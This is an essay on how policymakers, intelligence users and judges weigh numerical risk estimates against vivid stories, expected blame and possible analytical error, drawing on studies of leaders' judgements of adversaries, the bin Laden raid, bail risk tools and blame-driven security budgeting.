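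The policymakers may have had good reason not to change their beliefs more. The thirty models could share a mistake, so someone who knows the field may sensibly allow for more uncertainty than their spread implies. Nobody will know until 2100 whose probabilities were better. Many of the answers were also rough, since only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100% and the researchers had to rescale the rest. The comparison with the students is more informative, because they saw the same forecasts and had similar starting beliefs. It suggests that expertise, confidence or official duties made the policymakers harder to persuade, but it doesn't show which of these mattered most.

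The format of the forecasts made some difference to the policymakers but had no significant effect on the students. Every policymaker saw a chart with a box covering the central 90% of the projections and a line at the average. Some also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and others saw a dot for every model. The version with a dot for every model brought more policymakers closer to the forecasts in every temperature range except the one above 4°C. They did not find it more credible than the other versions, but they may have found it more informative, because it showed that most models clustered together and that the average did not depend on a few extreme ones.

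This is compatible with Dieckmann's result, in which a range around the estimate weakened the number's influence. The policymakers all saw a range, and the benefit came from seeing the separate estimates that produced it. A range of 1% to 10% alone doesn't show whether most analysts agree on about 5% or are split between the two ends, and that difference matters to an official with a 4% threshold.

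### Choosing a format

For a report that includes evidence, a single percentage is the best-supported way to get readers to use the number, though the advantage is modest and was found in lay readers. A range is still worth giving because it helps the official judge whether further enquiries might change the decision. The range may do less damage if it comes after the official has compared the best estimate with the threshold, or if the report shows each analyst's figure instead of only the lowest and highest. None of these experiments tested either arrangement with a threat report. Words for probability are of little use because readers can't combine them or compare them with a threshold.

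Frequencies and vivid descriptions are harder to justify. In the clinician studies, they made some people more cautious about a patient whose risk had not changed, and the studies don't show that the extra caution went to the right patients. An agency that uses "20 out of 100" because it prompts more action has in effect lowered its officials' thresholds for acting without telling them. If the agency thinks those thresholds are too high, it should openly argue for lower ones.

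Even without knowing the research, an official can check whether the form of a risk estimate is influencing a decision. Before signing, the official can rewrite the estimate in another form, such as changing "20 out of 100 will" to "80% won't", and ask whether the decision would be the same. If it would change, the official has not yet settled on a threshold, and choosing a format will not provide one.

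## How leaders, intelligence users and judges treat estimates

Most participants in the experiments on risk messages had nothing to lose by misreading a number. Political leaders and judges have more at stake, including their reputations, and they also have advisers and experience. Archives and court records give some idea of how they treat estimates in real decisions. However, threats were not randomly assigned to leaders, so it is harder to say why a leader made a particular decision.

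### What leaders notice about an adversary

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former decision-makers and intelligence officials.

According to the behavior thesis, observers look at actions that require some sacrifice from the adversary, such as sending troops abroad or signing a binding arms treaty. They should ignore friendly speeches, because a hostile state could make the same speeches without sacrificing anything. According to the capabilities thesis, observers look at weapons, and take a military build-up as a sign of hostile plans and a reduction as a sign of peaceful ones. Neither thesis gives a particular reason to expect a president and his intelligence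 agencies to rely on different evidence.

Yarhi-Milo's own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that leaders give most weight to information that fits their expectations and their theories of how the adversary behaves, and to vivid information (in Nisbett and Ross's sense), especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leader. Intelligence organisations rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons, which they can count and track for years.

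The intelligence reports in her cases were mostly judgements in words and came with no record of accuracy, so they were not calibrated estimates. The cases can only show whether leaders prefer personal impressions to systematic analysis, which is similar to preferring vivid narratives to calibrated estimates, but not the same.

Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 hopeful about the Soviet Union, but his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was more suspicious. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia in 1978, Brzezinski saw their intervention as part of a larger plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as opportunism. In February that year, Brzezinski gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out the Soviet military build-up, which would have helped Brzezinski's case.

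Carter came round to Brzezinski's view only after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. An invasion is a costly action, so the behavior thesis explains part of his change of mind, but it doesn't explain why Vance considered the same invasion an aberration. Yarhi-Milo thinks Carter also took the invasion personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and believed they understood each other. Carter felt that Brezhnev insulted his intelligence by claiming the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

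American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they all based their arguments on the military balance. The CIA thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic, while the military agencies thought it was expansionist. In a joint estimate from 1978, they expected Soviet assertive behaviour to continue as long as Soviet leaders believed their strength was growing and the West's was declining.

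Ronald Reagan's view moved in the opposite direction. He believed well into his second term that the Soviet Union wanted to expand, but between 1985 and 1988 he met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him almost as a friend. He was impressed when people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, although this required little sacrifice from the Soviet government. Actions that required more sacrifice also influenced him, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan that began in 1988. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, had less contact with Soviet leaders and never changed his mind.

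The agencies described Gorbachev's offers as tactics to gain time and restore Soviet strength. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they published an estimate that still called the Warsaw Pact's intentions hostile. In *Q&A* (Debenedetti, 2016), Yarhi-Milo said Reagan "essentially ignored" their assessments. She held the agencies partly responsible because, in her view, they had not explained their way of thinking to policymakers.

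In Britain, Neville Chamberlain relied on his impressions of Hitler during the crisis of September 1938. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Some of his ministers thought that Hitler's broken promises were better evidence. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had been warning since 1934 that Hitler meant to expand. He based his warnings on what German leaders did, said and wrote. Chamberlain held to his view until German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939.

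The British Chiefs of Staff judged the danger from Germany by its rearmament. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after the war actually began. Their reports are weaker evidence for the selective attention thesis than the American reports, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence and the Chiefs had an institutional reason to focus on weapons.

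Yarhi-Milo concludes that all three cases strongly support her account of leaders. The behavior thesis does moderately well, while the capabilities thesis describes the intelligence organisations well but the leaders badly. The reasons leaders give in public may not be their real ones, and Reagan had diplomatic grounds for calling Gorbachev a friend. But Yarhi-Milo also found such reasoning in private letters and minutes.

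She does not test whose assessments were correct, because that would require knowing what German and Soviet leaders intended. The cases therefore don't show that leaders would have done better to trust their agencies. Chamberlain's confidence in his own impression looks disastrous now, but Reagan's looks better than the agencies' judgments, which relied on overestimates of Soviet arms. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, admitted that he had never met Brezhnev and that Carter might understand him better.

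Vivid information sometimes reassured leaders. Chamberlain and Reagan both felt less threatened after meeting their adversaries. Vivid events did make the danger seem worse, as is usually assumed, to Carter after the invasion of Afghanistan and to Chamberlain after Hitler broke his personal assurances by occupying Czechoslovakia. An official who prefers vivid evidence can just as easily be too calm as too alarmed, particularly when the adversary is courteous.

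### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, American analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, partly because they had followed a man they believed was his former courier. But the occupant could have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses journalists' accounts to describe the numerical estimates that reached President Obama. The head of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most people were around 80%. A "Red Team" assigned to question the evidence said 30% or 40%.

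Obama complained that these probabilities "disguised uncertainty" and reportedly concluded that the chance was about 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser think his estimate should have been higher. If four estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the sensible figure is their average, 69%. They also argue that the Red Team's 40% should have counted for less, since its members had orders to be sceptical. Leaving it out would raise the average to 78%.

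People who are unsure of a probability often adjust it towards caution. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that this confuses how likely an outcome is with how much it matters. A cautious adviser would lower the estimated chance that bin Laden was in the compound, to avoid a failed raid, but raise the estimated chance of a terrorist attack, to avoid missing one. They do not object to caution itself. In the threshold formula for the guards, caution belongs in the value placed on the loss, where other people can see it, rather than in the probability.

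A simple average is right only if the analysts have seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. An official who averages them gets 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts would go above 40%, to about 84% if the facts are independent evidence. Averaging was more defensible in the bin Laden case because, according to Morell, everyone was looking at the same intelligence and differed because of past experience. His own caution came partly from the debate over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction nine years earlier, when he had seen how far partial information could mislead.

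*The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that Obama ever settled on 50%. In its reading, he realised that he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, whatever probability he was given. Obama's words fit either interpretation. In an interview a week after the raid, a clip of which was broadcast by WUSF (2014), he called it "a 55-45 situation" and added that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there.

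Whichever reading is right, Obama ordered the raid. If a chance of about 50% was enough for him, 69% would have been enough too, so the lower figure did not change the decision, and the episode is poor evidence that a story displaced an estimate. It does show that a leader who receives several probabilities may replace them with one of his own, which could matter a great deal in a closer case.

Obama also had to decide whether to wait. More surveillance might settle the question, but each week gave bin Laden more chance to notice that he was being watched. Analysts usually describe their confidence as low, medium or high, which doesn't help with this choice. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to state how far an estimate might move if they collected more information. They give three invented forecasts, all starting at 70%. The last column of the table is based on a president who would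 order the raid at any estimate above 40%.

| Where the estimate might be in a month | Chance that waiting would change the decision |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0% |
| 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 0% (a 5% chance) | 5% |
| 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (a 50% chance) or 0% (a 15% chance) | 15% |

The possible future estimates must average 70% in every row, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should already have raised it. But the president gains nothing by waiting in the first row, while waiting a month in the last row has a 15% chance of preventing a raid on the wrong house.

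### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a good reason to depart from an estimate. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster learns that the professor has just broken his leg. The forecaster should override the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury, which nearly rules out the trip.

It is usually hard to tell whether a judge has good reason to override a risk score. Something troubling in a defendant's file may be a decisive fact that the score omits, or it may be a detail that the score already includes or that predicts nothing. A single outcome can't show which it was, so researchers need to study many overrides and have a way to tell what would have happened without them.

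*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. A computer tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest, using facts such as age and past convictions. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. The 62 judges saw the scores along with other details, such as a description of the charges, and could override the recommendation. They detained 12% of the defendants the tool would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

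By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning failure to appear in court or a new arrest before the case ends. To judge their skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 90% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 90% who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who simply preferred to release more people therefore did not count as a bad predictor. This is the same distinction as in the guards example, between a different threshold for acting and a worse estimate.

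Judges are hard to compare with a risk tool because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. A judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, 12 of whom (15%) misbehave. The tool would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 10 of whom misbehaved. The judge detained the other 10, so the tool's rate would be 12.5% if all of them would have behaved, which is better than the judge's, and 25% if none would have, which is much worse. When Angelova and colleagues made the same two extreme assumptions about their real cases, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

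Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to estimate how many defendants would misbehave if all were released. Defendants came before whichever judge was on duty, so over time the judges saw similar people, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate for each judge's defendants against the share released, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everybody. The resulting estimate was 14.7% of all defendants. They repeated the exercise for defendants below various risk scores to find out how the tool would have done at each release rate.

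An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the judges' departures from the tool's ranking added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

The comparison with random choice is the least secure of these results. The judges released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. If 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved when released, only about 9% of the detained people would have, so the judges detained safer people than they released. That is possible, but the 14.7% estimate depends heavily on where the fitted line ends and has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 16%, the detained people would have been slightly riskier than the released ones. The finding that most judges did worse than the tool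 is more secure, and held up when Angelova and colleagues used other methods and other definitions of misconduct.

The judges who did worse than the tool also seem to have put less weight on a defendant's risk score after a frightening case involving someone else. After they heard a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whom the tool rated as low risk. Misconduct rates among the people they released did not detectably change. Angelova and colleagues regard their evidence about the reasons for the judges' performance as suggestive. Still, this is the field evidence closest to the vaccination experiments, in which a few individual cases affected people who had a statistic in front of them.

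The better judges reacted less to such cases and seem to have found some real "broken legs", facts the tool missed that justify overriding it. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges reported giving more weight to characteristics such as race. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court therefore can't identify its better judges by counting overrides, and it would struggle to identify them by their results because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

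Judges can also override a score because they have goals other than accurate prediction. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a score for the risk of reoffending. The scores affected sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges, following a long tradition, were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. A judge who does this may believe the score completely and be able to defend the decision, even if it would count as a mistake when judged only by reoffending.

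Following an algorithm's recommendations more closely doesn't always help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, perhaps because they feared blame. They returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

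Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations hired worse employees. But they cite another study in which doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, possibly because they knew more. The bail results probably apply best to settings like that court, where the judges usually made up their minds from a short report before the hearing and had little chance to learn anything the tool had missed.

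### Estimates that nobody uses

Officials also ignore estimates when no frightening story is competing with them, often because the estimate doesn't answer their question. Brzezinski complained that intelligence on the Soviet Union gave the president little help in working out what its leaders were trying to do. The agencies had spent years counting missiles, but a more accurate count would not have satisfied a president who wanted to know about intentions.

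*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, describes the same problem from inside government. Senior officials often did not know which risks to look at, and forecasters gave them precise answers to questions they had not asked. People who had built AI forecasting tools told the adviser that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than probabilities.

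This is one person's testimony, and the adviser resents how funders have spent their money and now runs an organisation that sells forecasting workshops. Some of it is still specific enough to be useful. The adviser says that if a minister's briefing includes a percentage, a senior official or the minister's private office is likely to send it back as too technical. If so, officials reject the number before the minister can decide whether to disregard it, and observers are wrong to blame the minister's psychology.

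The adviser also thinks forecasters care too much about small gains in accuracy. In the adviser's view, numbers are most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart, a disagreement that words like "likely" had hidden. This is plausible for many policy questions but less convincing for rare dangers, where the difference between 1% and 5% can determine whether the guards are worth hiring.

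An estimate can also come too late to help a leader, however accurate it is. Reagan and his secretary of state had changed their minds about Soviet intentions by mid-1988, but according to Yarhi-Milo the intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates until mid-1989, several months after Reagan left office.

Some estimates arrive in time but are too vague to use. American intelligence analysts have had a scale of seven terms for probability, with "remote" at the bottom. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. An official whose threshold for acting is 4% should act on the first but not the other two, and can't tell from the word which is meant. In an earlier article, *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), they drew on nearly 400 declassified American intelligence estimates. They argue that analysts' methods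 aim to eliminate uncertainty when they should measure it. Eliminating it is often impossible, they say, and trying to can make estimates less accurate and less useful.

Even a clear and timely number may have no effect if nobody has said what should follow from it. Kentucky courts provide a rare test, because judges there received a recommendation with the risk prediction in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding the recommendation changed bail decisions even when the prediction stayed the same. Albright measured this effect in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases.

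An agency could do something similar by writing, next to its 5% estimate, that the guards are worth their cost if the risk is above 4%. The official would then know that the estimate favors the guards and would have to give a reason for deciding against them. But the Kentucky judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants, and whoever sets the 4% threshold would gain some of the same influence over the official. The official should therefore agree to the threshold before seeing the estimate.

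## How expected blame shifts attention to feared events

An official can believe an estimate of 2%, agree that guards are worth hiring only above 4%, and still want to hire them. If the official declines and attackers strike, legislators will ask why nobody was guarding the building. If the official hires the guards and nothing happens, hardly anyone will ask about the $2 million. The official is therefore weighing the blame that would follow an attack, which the threshold formula leaves out. This differs from probability neglect, because the official knows what 2% means and might well decline the guards at 0.1%.

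Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) describe blame avoidance as officeholders' attempts to escape the losses that blame can bring. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about earning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Preventing an attack earns especially little credit, since voters can't see an attack that didn't happen.

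Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. On average, the managers said they had made 2.5 of the ten defensively, meaning that they thought one option was best for the organisation but deliberately chose another that was safer for themselves. The true figure could be higher, because few people like to admit this.

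### Judging a decision by its result

Suppose the official declines the guards when the estimated chance of an attack is 2%, and an attack follows. A critic with hindsight bias thinks the attack was always likely and the official should have seen it coming. A critic with outcome bias may accept that the chance was only 2%, but still thinks worse of the decision because of how it turned out.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated the second error by telling people the probabilities. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the medical cases, success raised the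 rating by 0.70 points, even though each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people. Each person saw only one version and had to state the 8% death rate correctly before answering. The outcome's effect on how people judged the decision was larger than in the original study, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 even among people who said the outcome should not count.

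The evidence for hindsight bias is less consistent. In *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), Fischhoff reported that people who learned how an event had ended came to see that ending as relatively inevitable. FORRT, an open-research group, lists three attempts to replicate the study, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. Dieckmann's readers also gave much higher probabilities once they knew that an attack had happened. The bias therefore probably exists, but its size seems to depend on the materials.

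Judging a decision by its result can be sensible. Baron and Hershey point out that an outsider often doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that a bad outcome is then some evidence of a bad decision. Security officials keep much of their evidence secret, so the public often has little besides the outcome to judge them by.

### Which attacks people blame a government for

Outcome bias alone would give an official a reason to fear every attack. Blame draws attention away from likely attacks and towards frightening ones only if it is heavier for the frightening ones. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) tested whether frightening attacks do bring heavier blame.

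They first asked 60 students how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Most (55%) wanted it to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, 27% wanted it to concentrate on the likeliest attacks, and 17% on the most severe. Only 1% chose the attacks that the public would blame the department for, and nobody chose the most upsetting ones. When another 38 students had to choose between likelihood and severity, 68% chose likelihood.

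Another 111 students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on six landmarks, such as the Brooklyn Bridge. Later in the same session, they rated how likely terrorists were to attempt each attack.

| Means of attack | Blame (0 to 6) | Likelihood of an attempt (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked aircraft | 3.50 | 3.69 |
| Truck bomb | 2.90 | 4.70 |
| Rocket launcher | 3.04 | 3.35 |

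The students thought truck bombs were more likely than hijacked aircraft but would blame the government more for the aircraft. Casualties can't explain this, because the stated death toll was the same for all three kinds of attack. Some students read that about 50 people would die and others about 300, but this made no difference to their ratings. The students may have been judging responsibility more than reacting to fear. They may have felt that the government had less excuse for a hijacking after 2001, or that airport security was more clearly its job.

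The next study involved 293 members of a society for decision analysts, whose profession recommends weighing outcomes by their probabilities. Half rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and half rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then rated how much budget priority each attack should get. Within individuals, priorities correlated on average 0.63 with blame and 0.23 with likelihood. When McGraw and colleagues averaged the ratings for each attack, the correlations across the 14 attacks were 0.89 and 0.10. Analysts with doctorates and at least ten years' experience showed much the same pattern.

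These correlations don't show that the analysts were trying to avoid blame. In a third study, of 115 adults and 12 attacks, budget priority again correlated with blame (0.79), but it correlated more strongly with severity (0.94). When McGraw and colleagues controlled for severity, the correlation between priority and blame fell below 0.36 and was no longer significant. People may have assigned both higher budget priority and more blame to the attacks that would do the most harm.

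Favouring severe attacks can also be correct. In the third study, an attack on a chlorine store would kill 17,500 people and a series of bombings would kill 100, so the bombings would have to be 175 times as likely as the chlorine attack for the expected deaths to be equal. A seven-point scale of likelihood can't show whether people believed in a difference that large. McGraw and colleagues looked for signs that people had weighted severity by likelihood and found none, but with only 12 attacks they could easily have missed them.

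In the last study, 180 adults judged the same 12 attacks, and half of them saw the attacks ranked by likelihood. The ranking supposedly came from experts, but McGraw and colleagues had compiled it from the answers of 20 ordinary people. Without the ranking, budget priorities had almost no relation to likelihood (a correlation of 0.03). With the ranking, people gave more priority to the likelier attacks (a correlation of 0.67). Blame had no relation to likelihood in either group.

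This study is the most useful for an official, because it suggests that stating the odds can win support for a sensible budget but won't reduce the blame after an attack. It is also one of the weakest, partly because each group had only about 18 people. The change in budget priorities was significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance, and a direct comparison of the effects on budgets and blame fell just short of significance. McGraw and colleagues also asked how easy attacks would be to prevent and found no link with blame. But people rated all 12 attacks as about equally easy to prevent, and none was a hijacking, so the hijacking result could still reflect a belief that the government should have been able to prevent the hijacking.

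### Two threats and one budget

An official has $2 million, enough to protect a city against either truck bombs or hijacked aircraft. Either attack would cost $100 million, and protecting against it would prevent half of that loss. Analysts put the chance of a truck bomb at 5% and of an aircraft attack at 2%.

The official also bears a personal cost if blamed for an attack. We measure this cost by how much public money the official would give up to avoid the blame, and assume the amount is $20 million for a truck bomb and $150 million for an aircraft attack. For simplicity, we also assume that nobody blames an official who paid for protection against the attack that happened.

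| | Truck bomb | Hijacked aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 2% |
| Expected loss prevented | $2.5 million | $1.0 million |
| Expected blame avoided | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Total benefit as the official sees it | $3.5 million | $4.0 million |

The public should prefer protection against truck bombs, which prevents $1.5 million more in expected losses. The official prefers protection against aircraft, which isn't even worth its price to the public. If K is the cost of blame, the official's action threshold changes from C/(eL) to

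p > C/(eL + K).

For aircraft, that lowers it from 4% to 1%.

A clearer report or a more accurate estimate would not solve this problem, because the official already believes the estimate and responds to it. If the chance of an aircraft attack fell from 2% to 1%, the attack's total in the last row would fall to $2 million, and the official would go back to truck bombs.

Blame reverses the official's choice only if an aircraft attack would bring far more of it than a truck bomb. If both attacks brought the same blame, the official would protect against truck bombs, since they are more likely to bring it. Here the blame for an aircraft attack has to exceed $125 million, more than six times the blame for a truck bomb. The students rated blame for an aircraft attack only 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. That rating can't be converted into dollars, but such a small gap suggests that blame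 would mostly change close decisions. McGraw and colleagues suspect that expected blame helps explain how much the American government spends on airline security, though they did not study actual budgets.

### Blame for false alarms and blame for misses

Officials can also face blame for reacting too strongly. After the attacks of September 2001, critics accused American intelligence agencies of failing to connect the evidence, and after the invasion of Iraq, of reading too much into it and seeing weapons that weren't there. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers argued that this "accountability ping-pong" changes how readily agencies give warnings without making the warnings more accurate.

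The sorting forecaster from the earlier example shows how this happens. Of the 100 threatened buildings, the high-risk half included nine of the ten that attackers struck. If an agency with this forecaster's skill warns only the high-risk half, it gives 41 false alarms and misses one attack. If critics punish it for the miss, it can warn everyone, which removes the miss but raises the false alarms to 90. If critics then complain about the false alarms, it can stop issuing warnings and miss all ten attacks, but neither change makes it better at identifying which buildings are likely to be attacked.

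An agency can also protect itself by being vague. An analyst who writes that a country "might eventually" break up, but only if its leaders manage badly and growth stalls, has made a forecast that no event can prove wrong. Tetlock and Mellers think this is a rational response to critics who will punish a clear forecast whenever it fails. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty, and that this harms their most important decisions.

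Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to make numerical forecasts and score them over long periods. Agencies could then use the scores to test which analysts, training courses and methods work, instead of assuming that their existing methods do. Political critics would also make forecasts and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. A critic who always predicted disaster would score poorly over time, as would an agency that never warned anyone.

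They admit that nobody knows how much accuracy the agencies could gain, and that the first agency to try this would take a risk. It would expose its mistakes and might do worse than its critics or a prediction market, where people bet on events. They still think the risk is worthwhile because the programme would cost far less than a single bad judgement. If the programme cost $10 million and such a judgement would cost $10 billion, lowering the probability of that judgement by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to break even.

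### Would a good record protect the official?

If an agency published its estimate, its past accuracy and the threshold it uses, the public would no longer have to guess from an attack what the official knew. That would remove the best reason for judging the official by the result, but it would probably not remove outcome bias. The people who rated the heart operation knew the exact death rate and still judged the physician by whether the patient lived. The readers in Dieckmann's study blamed the analysts about equally whether or not the report had included a probability.

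But none of these experiments showed people a track record of past estimates. Someone who hears that an agency gave 300 threats a 2% chance, and that six of them led to attacks, may be more forgiving than someone who hears only that the chance was 2%. Nobody seems to have tested this with a frightening event, and track records are likely to include the fewest cases for the rare disasters that bring the most blame. After an attack, critics could also use the published estimate as proof that the official knew of the danger and did nothing.

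The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports a study by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan of how elected officials use performance data on ordinary public services. The data made officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor. Managers would therefore gain little from publishing good results and would be blamed for bad ones.

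A record is more likely to help an official if the inquiry has time to study it, especially if the official also followed a threshold that legislators approved before they knew who would be attacked. Weaver observed that politicians who fear blame sometimes give up discretion, even when keeping it could earn them credit, so some may welcome a rule that decides for them. AI developers who announce in advance which test results will lead to stronger safeguards could benefit in the same way. An inquiry can also ask its members to explain how the opposite outcome could have happened. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which people showed less hindsight bias after doing this.

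McGraw and colleagues suggest shielding officials from public pressure by giving them fixed or lifelong appointments, as some judges have. Such pressure seems to matter, since the bail judges detained more defendants just before an election. But officials whom nobody can remove have less to fear from carelessness as well as from bad luck. Organisations may have less drastic options. In *Coping with uncertainty*, a scenario experiment with 315 managers, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) found more defensive decisions when managers had neither an authentic leader nor psychological safety, the sense that they could speak up or make a mistake without punishment. Having either one offset the lack of the other. A superior who promises not to punish reasonable decisions could therefore lower K, but has little control over what newspapers and voters will do.

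### Dread as a democratic preference

An official who protects a city against aircraft may be doing what the public wants. People may dread a hijacking more than a truck bomb that kills as many people, and in a democracy they are entitled to decide which losses matter most to them. An official who dismisses that dread as a mistake is replacing the public's values with their own. Fear is also a harm in itself, as Sunstein argued.

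This is a good reason to change the value of L. In the example, protection against aircraft becomes the better choice if the public would count the loss from an aircraft attack as more than $250 million, compared with $100 million for a truck bomb. People can debate whether one attack is two and a half times as bad as the other. At $250 million, the threshold for aircraft is 1.6%, so the measure would still not be worth buying at an estimate of 1%.

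Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies keep their probabilities neutral, however dreaded the event, and let elected leaders choose how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms. Leaders who find even a 1% chance of a miss intolerable could defend that view in public, but could not press analysts to raise the 1% to 10%. Tetlock and Mellers expect politicians to dislike this arrangement because few would admit to tolerating any risk of missing a radiological bomb, even though zero tolerance, taken literally, means accepting unlimited false alarms.

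Public dread also doesn't justify counting the official's own blame. The $150 million in the example is what the official would give up to avoid criticism, and the public gains nothing when the official avoids it. Officials can test for self-protection by asking whether they would still choose the aircraft measure if nobody could trace the decision to them.

It is also hard to tell what the public wants. When McGraw and colleagues asked students for a general rule, none wanted the government to concentrate on the most upsetting attacks. The students may have rejected that rule because it sounds foolish when stated baldly, and 60 students are a small sample. But the adults in the last study gave more priority to likelier attacks once they could see which those were, so the priorities people express without seeing probabilities may not be the ones they would hold on reflection. An official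 who wants to respect public dread should ask people about it before an attack, and show them the estimates when asking.

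## When giving the threat model more weight is reasonable

An official can have good reasons to depart from an estimate, though fear and expected blame are poor ones. The analysts may have made a mistake in their reasoning. The attackers may change their plans once the guards arrive. The danger may be so unfamiliar that nobody can put a number on it, or something may have happened that the analysts didn't know about. Any of these can justify giving the threat model more weight, but the official still has to decide how much more, and that usually means using probabilities again.

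### The analysts may have made a mistake

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of a catastrophe if the physicists' argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

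where the vertical bar means "given that". The physicists have supplied P(X | A). If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is faulty, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. The difference could change a decision. A precaution that costs $2 million and would prevent half of a $1 trillion loss is worth buying when the risk is above 4 in a million, so it fails on the physicists' figure and passes on the corrected one.

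The argument depends on careful people making serious mistakes at least this often, and the evidence suggests that they do. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they left out the contribution of lithium-7. In an influential safety analysis for an American particle collider, the estimate that one of the risks was below 2 in a billion per year depended on about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

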